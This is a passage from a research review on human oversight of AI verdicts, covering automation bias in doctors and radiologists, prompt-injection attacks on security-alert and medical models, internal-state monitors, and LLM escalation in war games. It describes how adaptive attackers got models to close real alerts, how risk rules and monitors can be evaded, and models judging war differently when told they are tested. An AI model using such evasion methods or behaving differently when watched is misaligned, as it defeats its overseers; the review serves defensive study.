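These averages cover all six cases, but only three had planted errors. If the whole effect came from those three, the flawed advice lowered the score on each by about 28 points. According to NEJM Clinician, only about 70% of the participants consulted the model, so the loss among doctors who read the bad advice could have been about 40 points. That loss would be smaller if doctors who noticed an error also began to distrust the good recommendations and scored lower on the other cases as a result.

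The trial is good evidence that wrong advice can still mislead doctors after 20 hours of training, but it can't show whether the training helped, since every participant had it. No group worked without the model, so the doctors with flawed advice may have done worse than they would have done alone, or the three good recommendations may have made up for the three bad ones. The trial was also small, with 22 doctors in each group instead of the planned 25. A later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested a possible remedy on 72 doctors.

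In ordinary use, a model's advice would rarely be wrong in half of all cases, but doctors would not necessarily be safer. *What is Human in Judgment?* cites a review by Lyell and Coiera, who found that people make more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate system than with one whose accuracy varies. A doctor who has seen 50 good recommendations may check the next one less carefully than a participant who has just seen two bad ones.

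### Radiologists who saw altered images

In the doctors' trial, the description of the patient stayed accurate, so a careful reader could still find the truth. Zhou, Zuley and colleagues (2021) altered the evidence itself in *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety*. They trained an image-recognition network, not a language model, to classify mammograms (breast X-rays) as cancerous or normal, and trained other programs to add signs of cancer to normal images or remove them from cancerous ones.

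The classifier misclassified the altered images in 251 of the 363 cases it had originally classified correctly, or 69.1%. The alterations succeeded more often when they removed a cancer than when they added one. The classifier missed 42 of the 44 cancers that the program had removed, and reported cancer in 209 of the 319 altered normal images.

Five breast-imaging specialists then looked at 436 images, half of them altered, and judged whether each was real. Afterwards they studied 100 examples, each showing a real image, its altered version and the difference between them, and then took a similar test with new images.

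| Reader's experience | Altered images spotted, before and after teaching | Real images recognised, before and after teaching |
|---|---|---|
| 14 years | 29%, 30% | 94%, 85% |
| 13 years | 51%, 65% | 65%, 49% |
| 12 years | 35%, 51% | 100%, 97% |
| 7 years | 71%, 70% | 94%, 95% |
| Under 1 year | 44%, 27% | 61%, 65% |

The share of altered images spotted means little without the share of real images recognised. The reader with 13 years of experience spotted about half of the altered images but failed to recognise a third of the real ones. After the teaching, this reader spotted more altered images only by becoming more suspicious of all the images, and overall accuracy stayed about the same. Only the reader with 12 years of experience improved in overall accuracy. Readers with more experience were not better at detecting altered images, and the two readers who spent the most time on the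 images were the least accurate.

Tampering would be much rarer in practice than in this test. If one image in 1,000 were altered, even the best reader, who spotted 71% of altered images and wrongly rejected 6% of real ones, would raise about 84 false alarms for every altered image caught. The radiologists in the test were also told to look for altered images, whereas in a clinic they look for cancer and have no particular reason to doubt that an image is genuine.

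In a clinic, however, radiologists also have information that was missing from the test, such as earlier scans and the patient's history. They would be suspicious if a tumour that was visible last year had vanished without treatment. The readers in the study also made no diagnosis and saw no AI verdict, so the study measured how well specialists detect altered images, not how often they would accept the classifier's mistake. If a program has removed every visible sign of a cancer from an image, a radiologist may call it normal without any influence from the AI.

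### How common automation bias is among experts

Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, argue that much of the evidence for automation bias comes from people with no reason to care. They count nine studies that found it and four that did not. Five of those that found it used online workers paid to do many small tasks, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend, and two gave experts a task unrelated to their jobs. Three others had experts do their own kind of work, as did all four studies that found no automation bias. Ziadeh and Knoche call the evidence from those three "much weaker".

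The argument is plausible, and it fits the difference between cadets and the public. But the review covers few studies, and its breakdown of the nine studies adds up to ten. The studies differed in their tasks as well as their participants. In many of those that found automation bias, participants made predictions, which are harder to check than a diagnosis.

Wrong advice can mislead even experts working in their own field. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on the standard scale for suspected cancer. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, which was presented as the output of a new AI product but had been written by the experimenters. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the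 share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in an artery) on brain scans, and an AI sometimes marked a harmless structure as one. Inexperienced readers rated 63% of these wrongly marked scans as unremarkable without the AI and only 23% with it. Very experienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable both times. Each percentage comes from only 30 readings, so the study could have missed a modest effect on the very experienced readers.

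Two differences between the experiments could explain the contrast. A marked spot on a brain scan gives the expert something definite to inspect, while a rating for suspected cancer involves more judgement. The mammogram study also began by building trust. Neither explanation has been tested directly.

Other studies also found that beginners are at greater risk. *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology* identifies young pathologists as the most vulnerable group. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, which tested people reading X-rays, wrong AI feedback lowered accuracy by 4.8 percentage points overall and by 9.6 among students. Correct feedback raised overall accuracy by 13.4 points. At those rates, the AI would have to be wrong in almost three-quarters of cases before its advice did more harm than good. This strongly supports using such a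 system when errors are accidental, but it does not protect the cases an attacker picks so that the AI's answer will be wrong.

Experts outside medicine can also defer to AI in their own work. Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* reports a randomised experiment with more than 1,300 teachers, who were less likely to correct an unfairly harsh grade if they believed an AI had given it. The belief that an AI was responsible had an effect of its own here, unlike in the aircraft task.

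The evidence therefore supports a narrower claim than Ziadeh and Knoche's. Expertise usually reduces automation bias, sometimes to a level too low to measure, but experts doing their own work can still follow wrong advice in a large share of cases. An organisation can't infer from its reviewers' qualifications how they will behave.

### Errors chosen by experimenters and by attackers

Experimenters normally choose representative or convenient errors and report the average share that people accept. As with attacks on models, the average is a poor guide to the worst case. If reviewers are tested on ten wrong verdicts, and accept each of the first nine 20% of the time and the tenth 90% of the time, the average is 27%. But an attacker who can make the model produce the tenth verdict will get it past reviewers 90% of the time.

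Finding a model error that human reviewers will miss is harder than finding a text that fools the model. An attacker with a private copy of the model can practise on it, but cannot try thousands of deceptions on an army's officers. A fraudster who sends many emails can still learn which stories work, and anyone who knows the reviewers' job can guess which mistakes look routine.

Attackers can also choose when to cause errors. In the mammogram experiment, the ten correct suggestions at the start made the later errors more believable. The men who store rockets in the barn could likewise leave the army's model alone for months, until the officers rely on it. In the aircraft task the wrong advice came at random, so the experiment did not measure the effect of errors that begin only after people trust the advice.

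The most important difference from an attack is that the experimenters who gave wrong advice about an aircraft or a patient left the picture or case description accurate. A reviewer who ignored the advice could still get the right answer. An attacker alters the material itself, so an officer who distrusts the verdict on the barn and opens the file still finds the false post about irrigation pipe. Zhou and colleagues did alter the evidence, but they showed their readers no verdict. None of these experiments combined altered evidence with the verdict of a model it had misled, so how often reviewers would accept such a verdict remains unknown.

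A misled language model can write a fluent explanation that cites the planted evidence, whereas the aircraft adviser gave only an identification. *Augmentation or erosion?* considers it plausible that fluent, confident language makes automation bias more likely, but found no study that had tested this directly. The assistant may even be the attacker. Musaffar, Gokhale and colleagues (2025) found in *Learning to Lie* that a deliberately deceptive AI assistant can harm a human team's performance.

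Some differences between these experiments and a real attack help the reviewer. An experimenter can write any wrong answer without leaving a trace, but an attacker has to get the model to produce it, which may leave visible signs in the file, such as a strange sentence, a forged field or a claim that a phone call could disprove. Reviewers might do better against a clumsy attack of this sort than the doctors in the trial, who had no reason to suspect tampering.

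## Experiments on ways of sharing the decision

An organisation can divide the work between model and reviewer in several ways. It can set rules for which cases the model may decide alone, show reviewers a signal of how much to trust each verdict, monitor the model for signs of tampering, or ask reviewers for their opinion before they see the model's verdict. It can also add a second reviewer or train reviewers on known errors.

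Researchers have tested only some of these designs against an attacker. In the other tests, the advice contained errors but the information about the case was accurate, so the reviewer faced something closer to an accidental error than an attack.

| Design | Source of the errors | People who took part |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules on what the model may close | Simulated attackers, including an adaptive one | None |
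| Accuracy cues beside the advice | Experimenters, in the advice only | 72 doctors |
| Monitor of the model's internal state | Hidden instructions, none designed to evade the monitor | Two doctors, who read only the answers |
| Judgement before advice | Experimenters, in the advice only, or the model's own mistakes | Online participants and doctors |
| Second reviewer | Hidden instructions | The same two doctors |
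| Practice on known alterations | X-rays altered to fool a classifier | Five radiologists, who saw no AI verdict |

### Rules that limit what the model may close

Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, simulated the security monitoring of a large internet company. The simulated company has 200 employees and produces about 415,000 log entries a day. Ordinary detection software looks for suspicious signs and gives each a weight between 0 and 1. It then combines the weights for each person, device or program into a risk score:

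new risk = 1 − (1 − old risk) × (1 − weight of the new sign)

Two signs with weights of 0.6 and 0.5 give a risk of 0.8, and a third sign of 0.5 raises it to 0.9. When the risk is high enough, the software raises an alert. A language model reads the alert and up to 25 of the log entries behind it. If the model returns "benign" with enough confidence, the alert closes and no analyst sees it.

Canale first let the model judge every alert. Google's Gemini 4 and the smaller Gemini 3.1 flash-lite both closed about 90% of the false alarms, reducing the number left open from 32.7 a day to about three. But they also closed alerts raised by real attacks. One attack can raise several alerts, so Canale counts it as lost only if the model closes all of them. Of the 39 attacks that the detection software had found, Gemini 4 lost 12 (31%) and flash-lite lost 17 (44%).

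Unlike that test, the next one included an attacker, who added text to log fields that a real intruder could write to, such as the stated reason for using an emergency privilege. Fixed instructions to classify the alert as benign had little effect. Flash-lite closed one case because of them, and Gemini 4 closed none.

An adaptive attacker did better. It was another language model that saw only the verdict and rewrote its text after each failure. Its successful texts contained false statements, such as a claim of routine maintenance with an invented ticket number. Of 46 attacks that included a field the attacker could write in, flash-lite closed 19 without any added text and 34 when the attacker had up to eight attempts. Gemini 4 closed four of 28 without added text and eight when the attacker had up to four attempts. More than 80% of all attempts made the model call the case malicious, so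 an attacker would set off many alarms by practising on the live system, but could avoid them by practising on a private copy of the model.

In the complete system, rare and severe signs go straight to analysts, as does any alert with a risk of 0.9 or more. The model judges the remaining alerts and may close one only if its confidence is at least 0.9. Canale ran this system on three simulated two-day periods, or "worlds", containing 209 attacks. The detection software found 127, and analysts would have received 102 of these regardless of the model's output. The other 25 depended on Gemini 4, which closed none of them, so all 127 detected attacks, 61% of the total, reached analysts. The system also cut false alarms from 17.8 to 5.8 a day.

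The rules contributed less than this suggests. Gemini 4 closed 109 alerts that contained evidence of attacks, but each of those attacks had another alert that stayed open. The detection software in the complete system raises the risk assigned to linked people and devices, so one intrusion leaves alerts in several places. In one world, Gemini 4 kept 37% of attacks with simpler detection software and 67% with the linked version, at the same number of false alarms. Across the three worlds, the limits on risk and confidence prevented only four missed attacks. Applying the risk rule before the model instead of after it changed no decisions but avoided 19% of the calls to the model.

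Results were weaker in three worlds generated after Canale had fixed the design. The system kept 57% of attacks, and Gemini 4 lost four of the 23 that depended on it. The earlier result of none lost in 25 was compatible with a true loss rate of up to about 11%. Across all six worlds, Gemini 4 lost four of 48, or 8%.

Unfamiliar attacks caused far greater losses. In the first three worlds, the system detected 113 of 128 attacks (88%) of the types for which Canale had tuned the detection rules, but only 14 of 81 (17%) of other types. The other 67 never produced an alert, so neither the model nor an analyst would have examined them, and a better reviewer would not have helped.

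### How an attacker could get around the rules

Canale also tested the complete system against the adaptive attacker, which tried to hide seven attacks and failed each time. Gemini 4 closed the targeted alert in two cases, but each attack had another alert that the attacker could not alter. This supports using several sources that no single person controls. However, with only seven cases, the attacker's true success rate could still be about a third.

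A patient attacker might avoid the risk rule by waiting, because the risk score halves every six hours. If an intruder with a score of 0.8 waits that long, the score falls to 0.4, and a new warning sign scored at 0.5 raises it to 0.7 instead of 0.9. The model may then close the alert. A longer half-life would catch slower attacks but would also let harmless oddities accumulate. When Canale lengthened it from one hour to 24 in a simpler version of the system, false alarms rose from 9.7 to 120 a day.

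The rules also protect only against misses. Someone who wanted to exhaust the analysts could trigger severe signs on harmless accounts, and the model would not be allowed to close those alerts.

The confidence limit can fail even without an attacker. Canale trained a small open model, Qwen3-4B, on past alerts with their correct verdicts. Every training example gave a confidence of 0.9, so the model always reported 0.9 and the limit never stopped it. In the complete system, it missed 15 of the 25 attacks whose detection depended on it. A version that went through the training examples twice missed none, but let through 10.2 false alarms a day.

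Further training by trial and error, with a reward for good verdicts, made the model more willing to close alerts. The reward was 1 point for closing a false alarm and −1 for closing an attack. Sending an alert to a person earned 0.5 if it was an attack and nothing if it was not. For an alert with a probability *p* of being an attack, the expected rewards are

closing: (1 − *p*) − *p* = 1 − 2*p*

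sending to a person: 0.5*p*

so closing pays whenever *p* is below 0.4. Few security teams would accept that threshold. Before this training, the model wrongly closed 36% of alerts about attack types it had not seen. Afterwards it closed between 43% and 86% in six runs. Canale suggests the reward as a possible cause but could not confirm it, and a penalty five times as large had mixed effects.

### What the simulation leaves out

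The simulated company has complete logs and an accurate list of who owns each device, which makes it easier to connect the traces of an attack. On 58 days of real login records from Los Alamos National Laboratory, which came from a single source, the detection software found the laboratory's test attackers only once within a limit of 100 false alarms a day.

The simulation also contained about 49 attacks a day on 200 people, far more than a real company would face, so most of the files its analysts opened concerned real attacks. At a realistic attack rate, nearly all the files would be false alarms, and analysts might become less attentive.

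No people reviewed the alerts, so the 61% is the share of attacks that reached an analyst's queue. If analysts dismissed a fifth of those attacks, the share would fall to 49%. In a separate simulation of the response to alerts, a system in which a human reviewed every alert contained 32 attacks, with a median delay of 28.7 minutes and 76 reviews a day. When the model could act on its confident verdicts, the system contained 17 attacks, with a median delay of 8.9 minutes and six reviews a day. Two of the model's 16 daily actions targeted harmless activity. The faster system could still be better for attacks that do their damage within ten minutes.

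### Accuracy cues beside the advice

Rules can determine which cases reach a person, but the person may still accept a wrong verdict. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a trial with 72 doctors, tested whether a warning helps. The doctors, all trained in AI, diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had put serious errors into the advice for three of the cases. Half the doctors saw only the advice. The others also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on medical tests and a traffic-light signal for each case.

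According to the trial's registration, the light's colour depended on the average confidence that Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 reported in the advice. Red meant that the average was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange that it was above this but below 100%, and green that all three models were fully confident. One of the three models had also supplied the advice.

Doctors with the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The score covers all six cases, so if the whole gain came from the three with errors, it averaged about 15 points on those three. In the same research group's earlier trial, similar errors had lowered scores by 14 points across six cases. The cues may therefore recover about half of the lost points, although the two trials used different doctors and different versions of ChatGPT. The trial of the cues could not separate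 the effect of the light from that of the accuracy figure.

This is good evidence that an inexpensive warning can help with errors in the advice. An attack on the patient's record is harder to guard against, because the models behind the light would read the same record. Suppose ChatGPT's usual accuracy is 90%, and a planted note leads two of the raters to report 100% while the third reports 75%. The average is 92%, and the light turns orange. If all three report 100%, the light turns green, and a doctor who had doubts may drop them. Showing the lowest of the three ratings would keep a single low rating from being averaged away, but it would also put more red lights on sound advice. The general accuracy figure would also be misleading under attack, because it measures performance on ordinary cases.

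### Monitors that read the model's internal state

A monitor could avoid this problem by examining what happens inside the model. *What the model knows but does not say* (Hauke, Clusmann and colleagues, 2026) tested this on medical records. As a language model writes, its working state consists of long lists of numbers. A second model, which other researchers had trained for the purpose, translated these numbers into ordinary language. A third model read the translation and decided whether someone had manipulated the first. It never saw the patient's record, so instructions hidden there could not reach it directly.

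The researchers hid instructions in 50 hospital discharge letters. In one attack, the instructions were to write a reassuring summary without the diagnoses. In the other, they were to recommend nifedipine, a blood-pressure drug, and to present this as neutral advice. Each attack came in two forms, one written as a hospital style guide and the other as a forged command from the system's operator. The table gives the share of cases the monitor flagged in two open models, and the share it flagged when it read Gemma's answer instead.

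| Attack | Gemma 3 27B, internal state | Gemma 3 27B, answer | Llama 3.3 70B, internal state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omit diagnoses, style guide | 98% | 4% | 98% |
| Omit diagnoses, forged command | 90% | 2% | 100% |
| Omit diagnoses, no attack | 2% | 0% | 6% |
| Recommend drug, style guide | 78% | 24% | 34% |
| Recommend drug, forged command | 14% | 0% | 12% |
| Recommend drug, no attack | 2% | 4% | 12% |

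The monitor was very good at detecting omissions, which leave almost nothing suspicious in the answer. It did worst on the most effective attack, a forged command that made Gemma recommend nifedipine in all 50 cases. The monitor flagged only seven of them. On Llama, it flagged this attack no more often than it flagged clean letters.

None of the attacks was designed to evade the monitor. Hauke and colleagues say the strongest test still to be done is one with attacks that are. The third model's prompt also described the kinds of manipulation to look for, so the results apply to known types. All of the attacks gave instructions, so the experiment did not cover false information without instructions, such as a forged test result. This would be a harder test than a hidden command, because the reasoning of a model that relied on the forged result might look like ordinary reasoning about a different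 patient.

False alarms remain a problem too. If one letter in 1,000 were altered, flagging 2% of clean letters would mean about 20 false alarms for each altered letter. The method also requires an extra translation for every word of the answer and access to the model's internal numbers, which customers of closed commercial models do not normally have.

### Judgement before advice

Another approach is to make people think before they see the machine's answer. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested several of these "cognitive forcing functions" on a task about the ingredients of meals. Depending on the design, participants had to decide before seeing the advice, wait for it, or ask for it. These designs reduced reliance on wrong advice more than explanations did, but mainly among people who enjoy thinking hard.

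Forcing designs also have drawbacks. According to *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (2024), people gave the worst ratings to the designs that worked best. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) notes that participants also followed correct advice less often. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study in which three forcing designs did not reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations on 373 people who assessed the risk of violence by psychiatric patients.

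In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) asked 150 people in Spain to read witness statements in three criminal cases and rate the probability of guilt as low, medium or high. A supposed AI system gave correct assessments in the first two cases and a wrong one in the third. One group rated each case before seeing the system's assessment, and the other group rated it afterwards.

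In the third case, 66% of those who judged before seeing the wrong assessment were right, compared with 37% of those who saw it first. But the people who judged first then saw the assessment and had to confirm or change it. Only 43% of them were right at that step, compared with 34% of the other group at the same step, a difference that could be due to chance.

Of the 74 people who judged first, 32 kept or reached the right answer, 10 accepted the machine's wrong answer, and 32 chose "medium". The wrong advice made many of them unsure. This uncertainty is less harmful if it leads to another check than if the organisation treats "medium" as permission to proceed.

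A second experiment with 260 people removed the ambiguous statements, so the right answer was obvious in all nine cases. People who judged before seeing the AI's advice again gave more accurate first ratings when the AI was wrong. But after seeing the wrong advice, 31% of them were right in all three of these cases, compared with 30% of the others. An early judgement therefore has little value if the person can quietly revise it.

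The organisation could instead record the first judgement and send every disagreement to someone else, as Agudo and colleagues recommend but did not test. In their first experiment, at least 66% of the wrong verdicts would have gone to that person. This could create a lot of work, though, because only 35% of the people who judged first were right in both of the cases where the advice was correct. If their errors in the two cases were unrelated, they were wrong or unsure about 40% of the time, and those cases would also need a third opinion.

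### When the model's advice is good

When the model is strong and no errors are planted, it may matter little whether people consult it before or after making their own judgment. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) gave 70 US doctors six diagnostic cases and a version of GPT-4 set up to discuss them. Doctors scored 75% without AI, 82% when they judged first and then consulted it, and 85% when they could use it from the start. The overall difference between the two orders could be due to chance, but doctors who used the model from the start did 8.9% better on the final diagnosis and next steps. The model alone scored close to 90%, so in this setting extra independence mostly kept doctors from benefiting from good advice.

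The trial also found that doctors' answers influenced the model. When doctors judged first, they pasted their answers into the model along with the case. Although the researchers had instructed the model to analyse the case independently before considering those answers, its list contained all three of the doctor's diagnoses in 48% of a sample of cases, compared with 3% when it had not seen them. If a false note deceived a doctor, the model could therefore appear to confirm the doctor's mistake independently.

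The software should record both the model's judgement and the doctor's before showing either one to the other. *Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology* also proposes this, though only as a hypothesis. This would stop the model and the doctor from copying each other, but the same forged record could still mislead both.

### A second reviewer

A second reviewer can catch errors that the first misses, provided that they do not both miss the same ones. In the earlier example of attacked cases, one reviewer who accepts 70% of the model's errors leaves a final error rate of 28%. Adding a second reviewer with the same acceptance rate would lower this to about 20% if their mistakes are independent, but would leave it at 28% if both accept the same errors.

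The study of internal monitoring offers rare data on how two reviewers perform under attack. To check the automated judge, a resident and a specialist independently read 234 of Gemma's answers for signs of manipulation. They agreed on 94% of the answers. Both flagged almost none of the answers with missing diagnoses, and the specialist's greater experience could not help, because neither doctor had the letter and a short, cheerful summary looks harmless without it.

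People did much better when the manipulation left traces. Hauke and colleagues also hid the drug instruction in medical images, as faint text below the picture. On average, the two doctors flagged 87% of the answers produced with the style guide and 74% of those produced with the forged command. The automated judge flagged 53% and 21% of the same answers. These doctors were looking for manipulation, so a busy colleague would probably catch fewer. Still, the result is a good reason to keep human readers for answers that promote something, and to give them the original record for answers that may leave something out.

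It also matters which decisions the second reviewer sees. Prison officials in Catalonia use a system called RisCanvi to estimate whether inmates will reoffend. Agudo and colleagues report that an official who changes the system's estimate needs another person to validate the change, and that officials disagree with the system only 3.2% of the time. Officials may often be right to agree. But if only changes need a second signature, accepting a wrong estimate is easier than correcting it, and the second person never sees the wrong estimates that the first accepted. An organisation worried about attacks would need to give the second reviewer a sample of accepted verdicts as well.

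### Practice on known errors

Reviewers might also learn to expect errors by practising on cases where the model is known to be wrong. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a pilot course in which second-year medical students heard a lecture on the strengths and limits of AI and then worked with a chatbot in a web application.

In the closest test with deliberately altered evidence, five radiologists looked for altered X-rays, and teaching improved the overall accuracy of only one of them. Practice can simply make people more suspicious, so it has to include some genuine cases, and the organisation has to measure how many genuine cases reviewers reject.

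New reviewers can learn to trust a model through ordinary work if it is accurate when they start. The radiologists in the mammogram experiment described in *Augmentation or erosion?* had the same kind of trust-building introduction, but a much shorter one.

Mixing a few known errors into daily work could counteract this, but estimating an acceptance rate of about 70% to within ten percentage points would take roughly 80 planted cases. At one a day, that is about four months of work for a single reviewer. The estimate would also apply only to the kinds of deception that the organisation had thought of planting.

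## Simulated military decisions by language models

An aircraft is either friendly or hostile, so researchers can count how many reviewers misidentify it. Whether to attack it, however, also depends on the law, the likely harm to civilians and what the enemy may do next, and experts can disagree sharply about the answer. To see how language models make such decisions, researchers put them in simulated conflicts and record what they choose.

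### How a crisis simulation works

This research began with *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera and colleagues, 2024). *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) reused its design and describes how it works. One language model plays eight countries, each with its own history and goals. The simulation begins either in a neutral situation, after an invasion, or after a cyberattack. On each of 14 simulated days, every country chooses from 27 actions, ranging from peace talks to a nuclear attack. A language model then summarises the results for the next day's prompt.

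Each action has a score, from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for a nuclear attack. Offsetting one nuclear attack would take 30 de-escalation actions, so a few rare events can dominate an average. The researchers ran each simulation ten times because a model's answers are partly random.

All five models escalated, often suddenly and unpredictably, and most occasionally chose violent or nuclear actions. GPT-4-Base was the most aggressive. It was the only model that developers had not trained further on human ratings of its answers. The others included GPT-4 and Claude 2.0, which are several generations old.

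### Which targets the models attacked

Drinkall (2025) adapted this design in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* to measure breaches of the laws of war, which forbid attacks aimed at civilians. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1 each played 30 simulations of an air conflict between six unnamed countries, ten in the South China Sea, ten in Eastern Europe and ten in the Middle East.

In each of 14 turns, a country could take up to three actions from a list of 30. Half of the list consisted of strikes: five on military targets, five on civilian targets such as hospitals and refugee camps, and five on dual-use targets such as bridges and power stations, which serve both civilians and armed forces. For a model with *R* simulations and *C* civilian strikes in each,

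civilian target rate = (*C*₁ + *C*₂ + … + *C*ᴿ) / *R*

The dual-use rate works the same way. Drinkall also assigned every civilian and dual-use target an expected number of civilian casualties, averaged from three real attacks. The number is 5 for a bridge and 210 for a hospital.

| | Llama 3.1 | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulations with at least one civilian strike | 67% | about 33% | 17% |
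| Civilian strikes per simulation | 3.47 | 1.50 | 0.90 |
| Dual-use strikes per simulation | 17.43 | 16.83 | 14.77 |
| Expected casualties per civilian or dual-use strike, turns 1–4 | 24.9 | 13.4 | 12.5 |
| Expected casualties per civilian or dual-use strike, turns 10–14 | 37.4 | 22.0 | 23.3 |

Six countries can take up to 252 actions in a simulation, and choosing at random from the list of actions would produce about 42 civilian strikes. Compared with this baseline, the models avoided civilian targets most of the time, but none did so reliably. Their strikes also became more harmful as the conflict went on, which a single-question test would not have shown.

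Drinkall concludes that the choice of model predicts legal and moral risk better than the region does. The results support this for civilian strikes. The odds of at least one such strike were about a tenth as high for Gemini as for Llama, while the regions did not differ significantly. For dual-use strikes, however, the models did not differ significantly but some regions did. Gemini attacked 1.82 times as many dual-use targets in the Middle East as in the South China Sea. With only ten simulations per model in each region, the study could have missed moderate regional differences in civilian strikes.

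The design probably exaggerates the differences between models, because an aggressive model faces five equally aggressive copies of itself. Drinkall also acknowledges that a list with so many strikes may have encouraged violence. No people played the same game, so the study cannot show whether officers would have done better.

### Nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, both sides predicted the other's move, announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Claude used tactical nuclear weapons or went further in 86% of its appearances, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. Only Gemini deliberately chose all-out nuclear war, which it did once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice when a random accident built into the game made its chosen action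 more extreme.

GPT-5.2 reached the tactical nuclear level in one of its six appearances without a deadline and in all eight appearances with a deadline. The games with deadlines also had different scenarios, so time pressure may not fully explain the difference. No model made a concession, although the list of actions included eight concessions, from a minor one to complete surrender.

Opponents also misjudged GPT-5.2 after it had repeatedly threatened more extreme action than it took. In one game, Gemini's reasoning included the possibility that these empty threats were hiding preparations for a real strike, but Gemini still predicted a less extreme move than the one GPT-5.2 then made.

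Nuclear use was much rarer when models answered single questions. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 76 expert-written escalation scenarios in which real countries were the decision-makers. The models could choose not to escalate, or to threaten or use conventional or nuclear force. They chose to use nuclear force in under 2% of answers and to threaten it in 8–22%, depending on the model. Payne's models could win or lose a long contest, which may explain much of the difference.

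Jensen and colleagues asked every question five times. All five answers agreed for only 43% of the escalation prompts, and for 24% the same model gave both nuclear and non-nuclear answers. An officer who asked once would not see this disagreement. Consistency also does not guarantee restraint. The most consistent model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, chose nuclear use most often, in 1.9% of its answers.

The answers varied more with the country being advised than with the model. Models threatened or used nuclear weapons in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States, while the averages for individual models ranged from 8% to 23%. Drinkall's simulations changed the location of the conflict but left the countries unnamed, so the finding about regions does not mean that geography is unimportant. Some of the variation between countries may be appropriate, because their nuclear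 policies differ.

### Prompts that change the decision

Elbaum and Panter argue that users can control escalation without technical skill. They repeated the neutral scenario with a small model, Mistral-7B, and tried two interventions. One lowered the temperature, a setting that controls how often a model picks less likely words. The other changed the prompt, for example by telling the model to write down de-escalation strategies before acting.

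| Setting | Average escalation score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1, original prompt | 6.37 | |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | 38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |
| Prompt to balance goals and risks | 4.61 | 28% |
| Prompt to consider de-escalation | 2.76 | 57% |

A short summary of research on escalation lowered the score by only 8%. Even with the best settings, countries became more aggressive over the 14 days, but their final scores were about 40% lower than with the original settings.

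With the de-escalation prompt, nuclear actions fell from 0.08 per country in each simulation to zero. This is limited evidence that the prompt works, because 0.08 amounts to only about six nuclear actions in all ten simulations. If those six came from two simulations in which countries retaliated against each other, there would be about an 11% chance of seeing none in another ten simulations even if the prompt had no effect.

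Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. Their results are a good reason to take these simple precautions, but they come from one small model. The score also doesn't measure whether a country achieved its goals, so a model that gave in to every demand would get an ideal score. If fewer than 50 added words can halve escalation, different additions may increase it.

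Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, found that wording could make a model more or less likely to launch a nuclear attack. Nine models advised a nuclear-armed country in the last round of a game against an opponent that could not retaliate. When the country was already certain to win, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched a nuclear attack in 40% of runs with an English prompt and in none with a Japanese prompt. Adding an instruction to reason in English to the English prompt raised the rate to 93%, while adding an instruction to reason in Japanese instead resulted in a rate of 37%.

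Gemini 3.1 Pro launched in 53% of runs in English, 13% in Japanese and 100% in French. A safety test in English alone could therefore make a model look safer or more dangerous than it is in other languages. Four other models launched in at least 83% of runs in every language.

Several models refused to answer when Touchent asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike, but all nine answered when the same choice was a move in a board game. Refusals therefore offer little protection against a user who rephrases the question. The game also made launching more attractive, because its prompt mentioned no victims and stated that the country's leaders expected to win. The launch rates are evidence of how strongly wording affects the models, but they do not measure how often the models would recommend a real nuclear attack.

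### How a test-like prompt changes judgements about war

Armies and developers test models before using them, assuming that the models will behave the same way afterwards. *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (Chupilkin, 2026) examined this assumption with 20 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. Each model played a leader deciding whether to start a war and rated its willingness from 0 to 100. Five forecasts, such as the probability of success and the number of civilian victims, could each be low or high, which gives 32 combinations. The models rated each combination ten times with an ordinary prompt and ten times with the sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values" added at the start.

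The sentence lowered average willingness from 20.7 to 7.3. Every model's average fell, by between 5.4 and 26.8 points. The largest drop was for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which then rated almost every war at zero.

The sentence also changed which forecasts mattered. Chupilkin measured the influence of each as

influence = |average rating when high − average rating when low| / standard deviation of the ratings

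The standard deviation measures how widely the ratings vary. Dividing by it makes the two prompts comparable even though the ratings with the added sentence were all close to zero.

| Forecast | Influence, ordinary prompt | Influence, test sentence added |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of success | 1.14 | 0.79 |
| Civilian victims | 0.81 | 0.88 |
| Domestic support | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Military victims | 0.33 | 0.12 |
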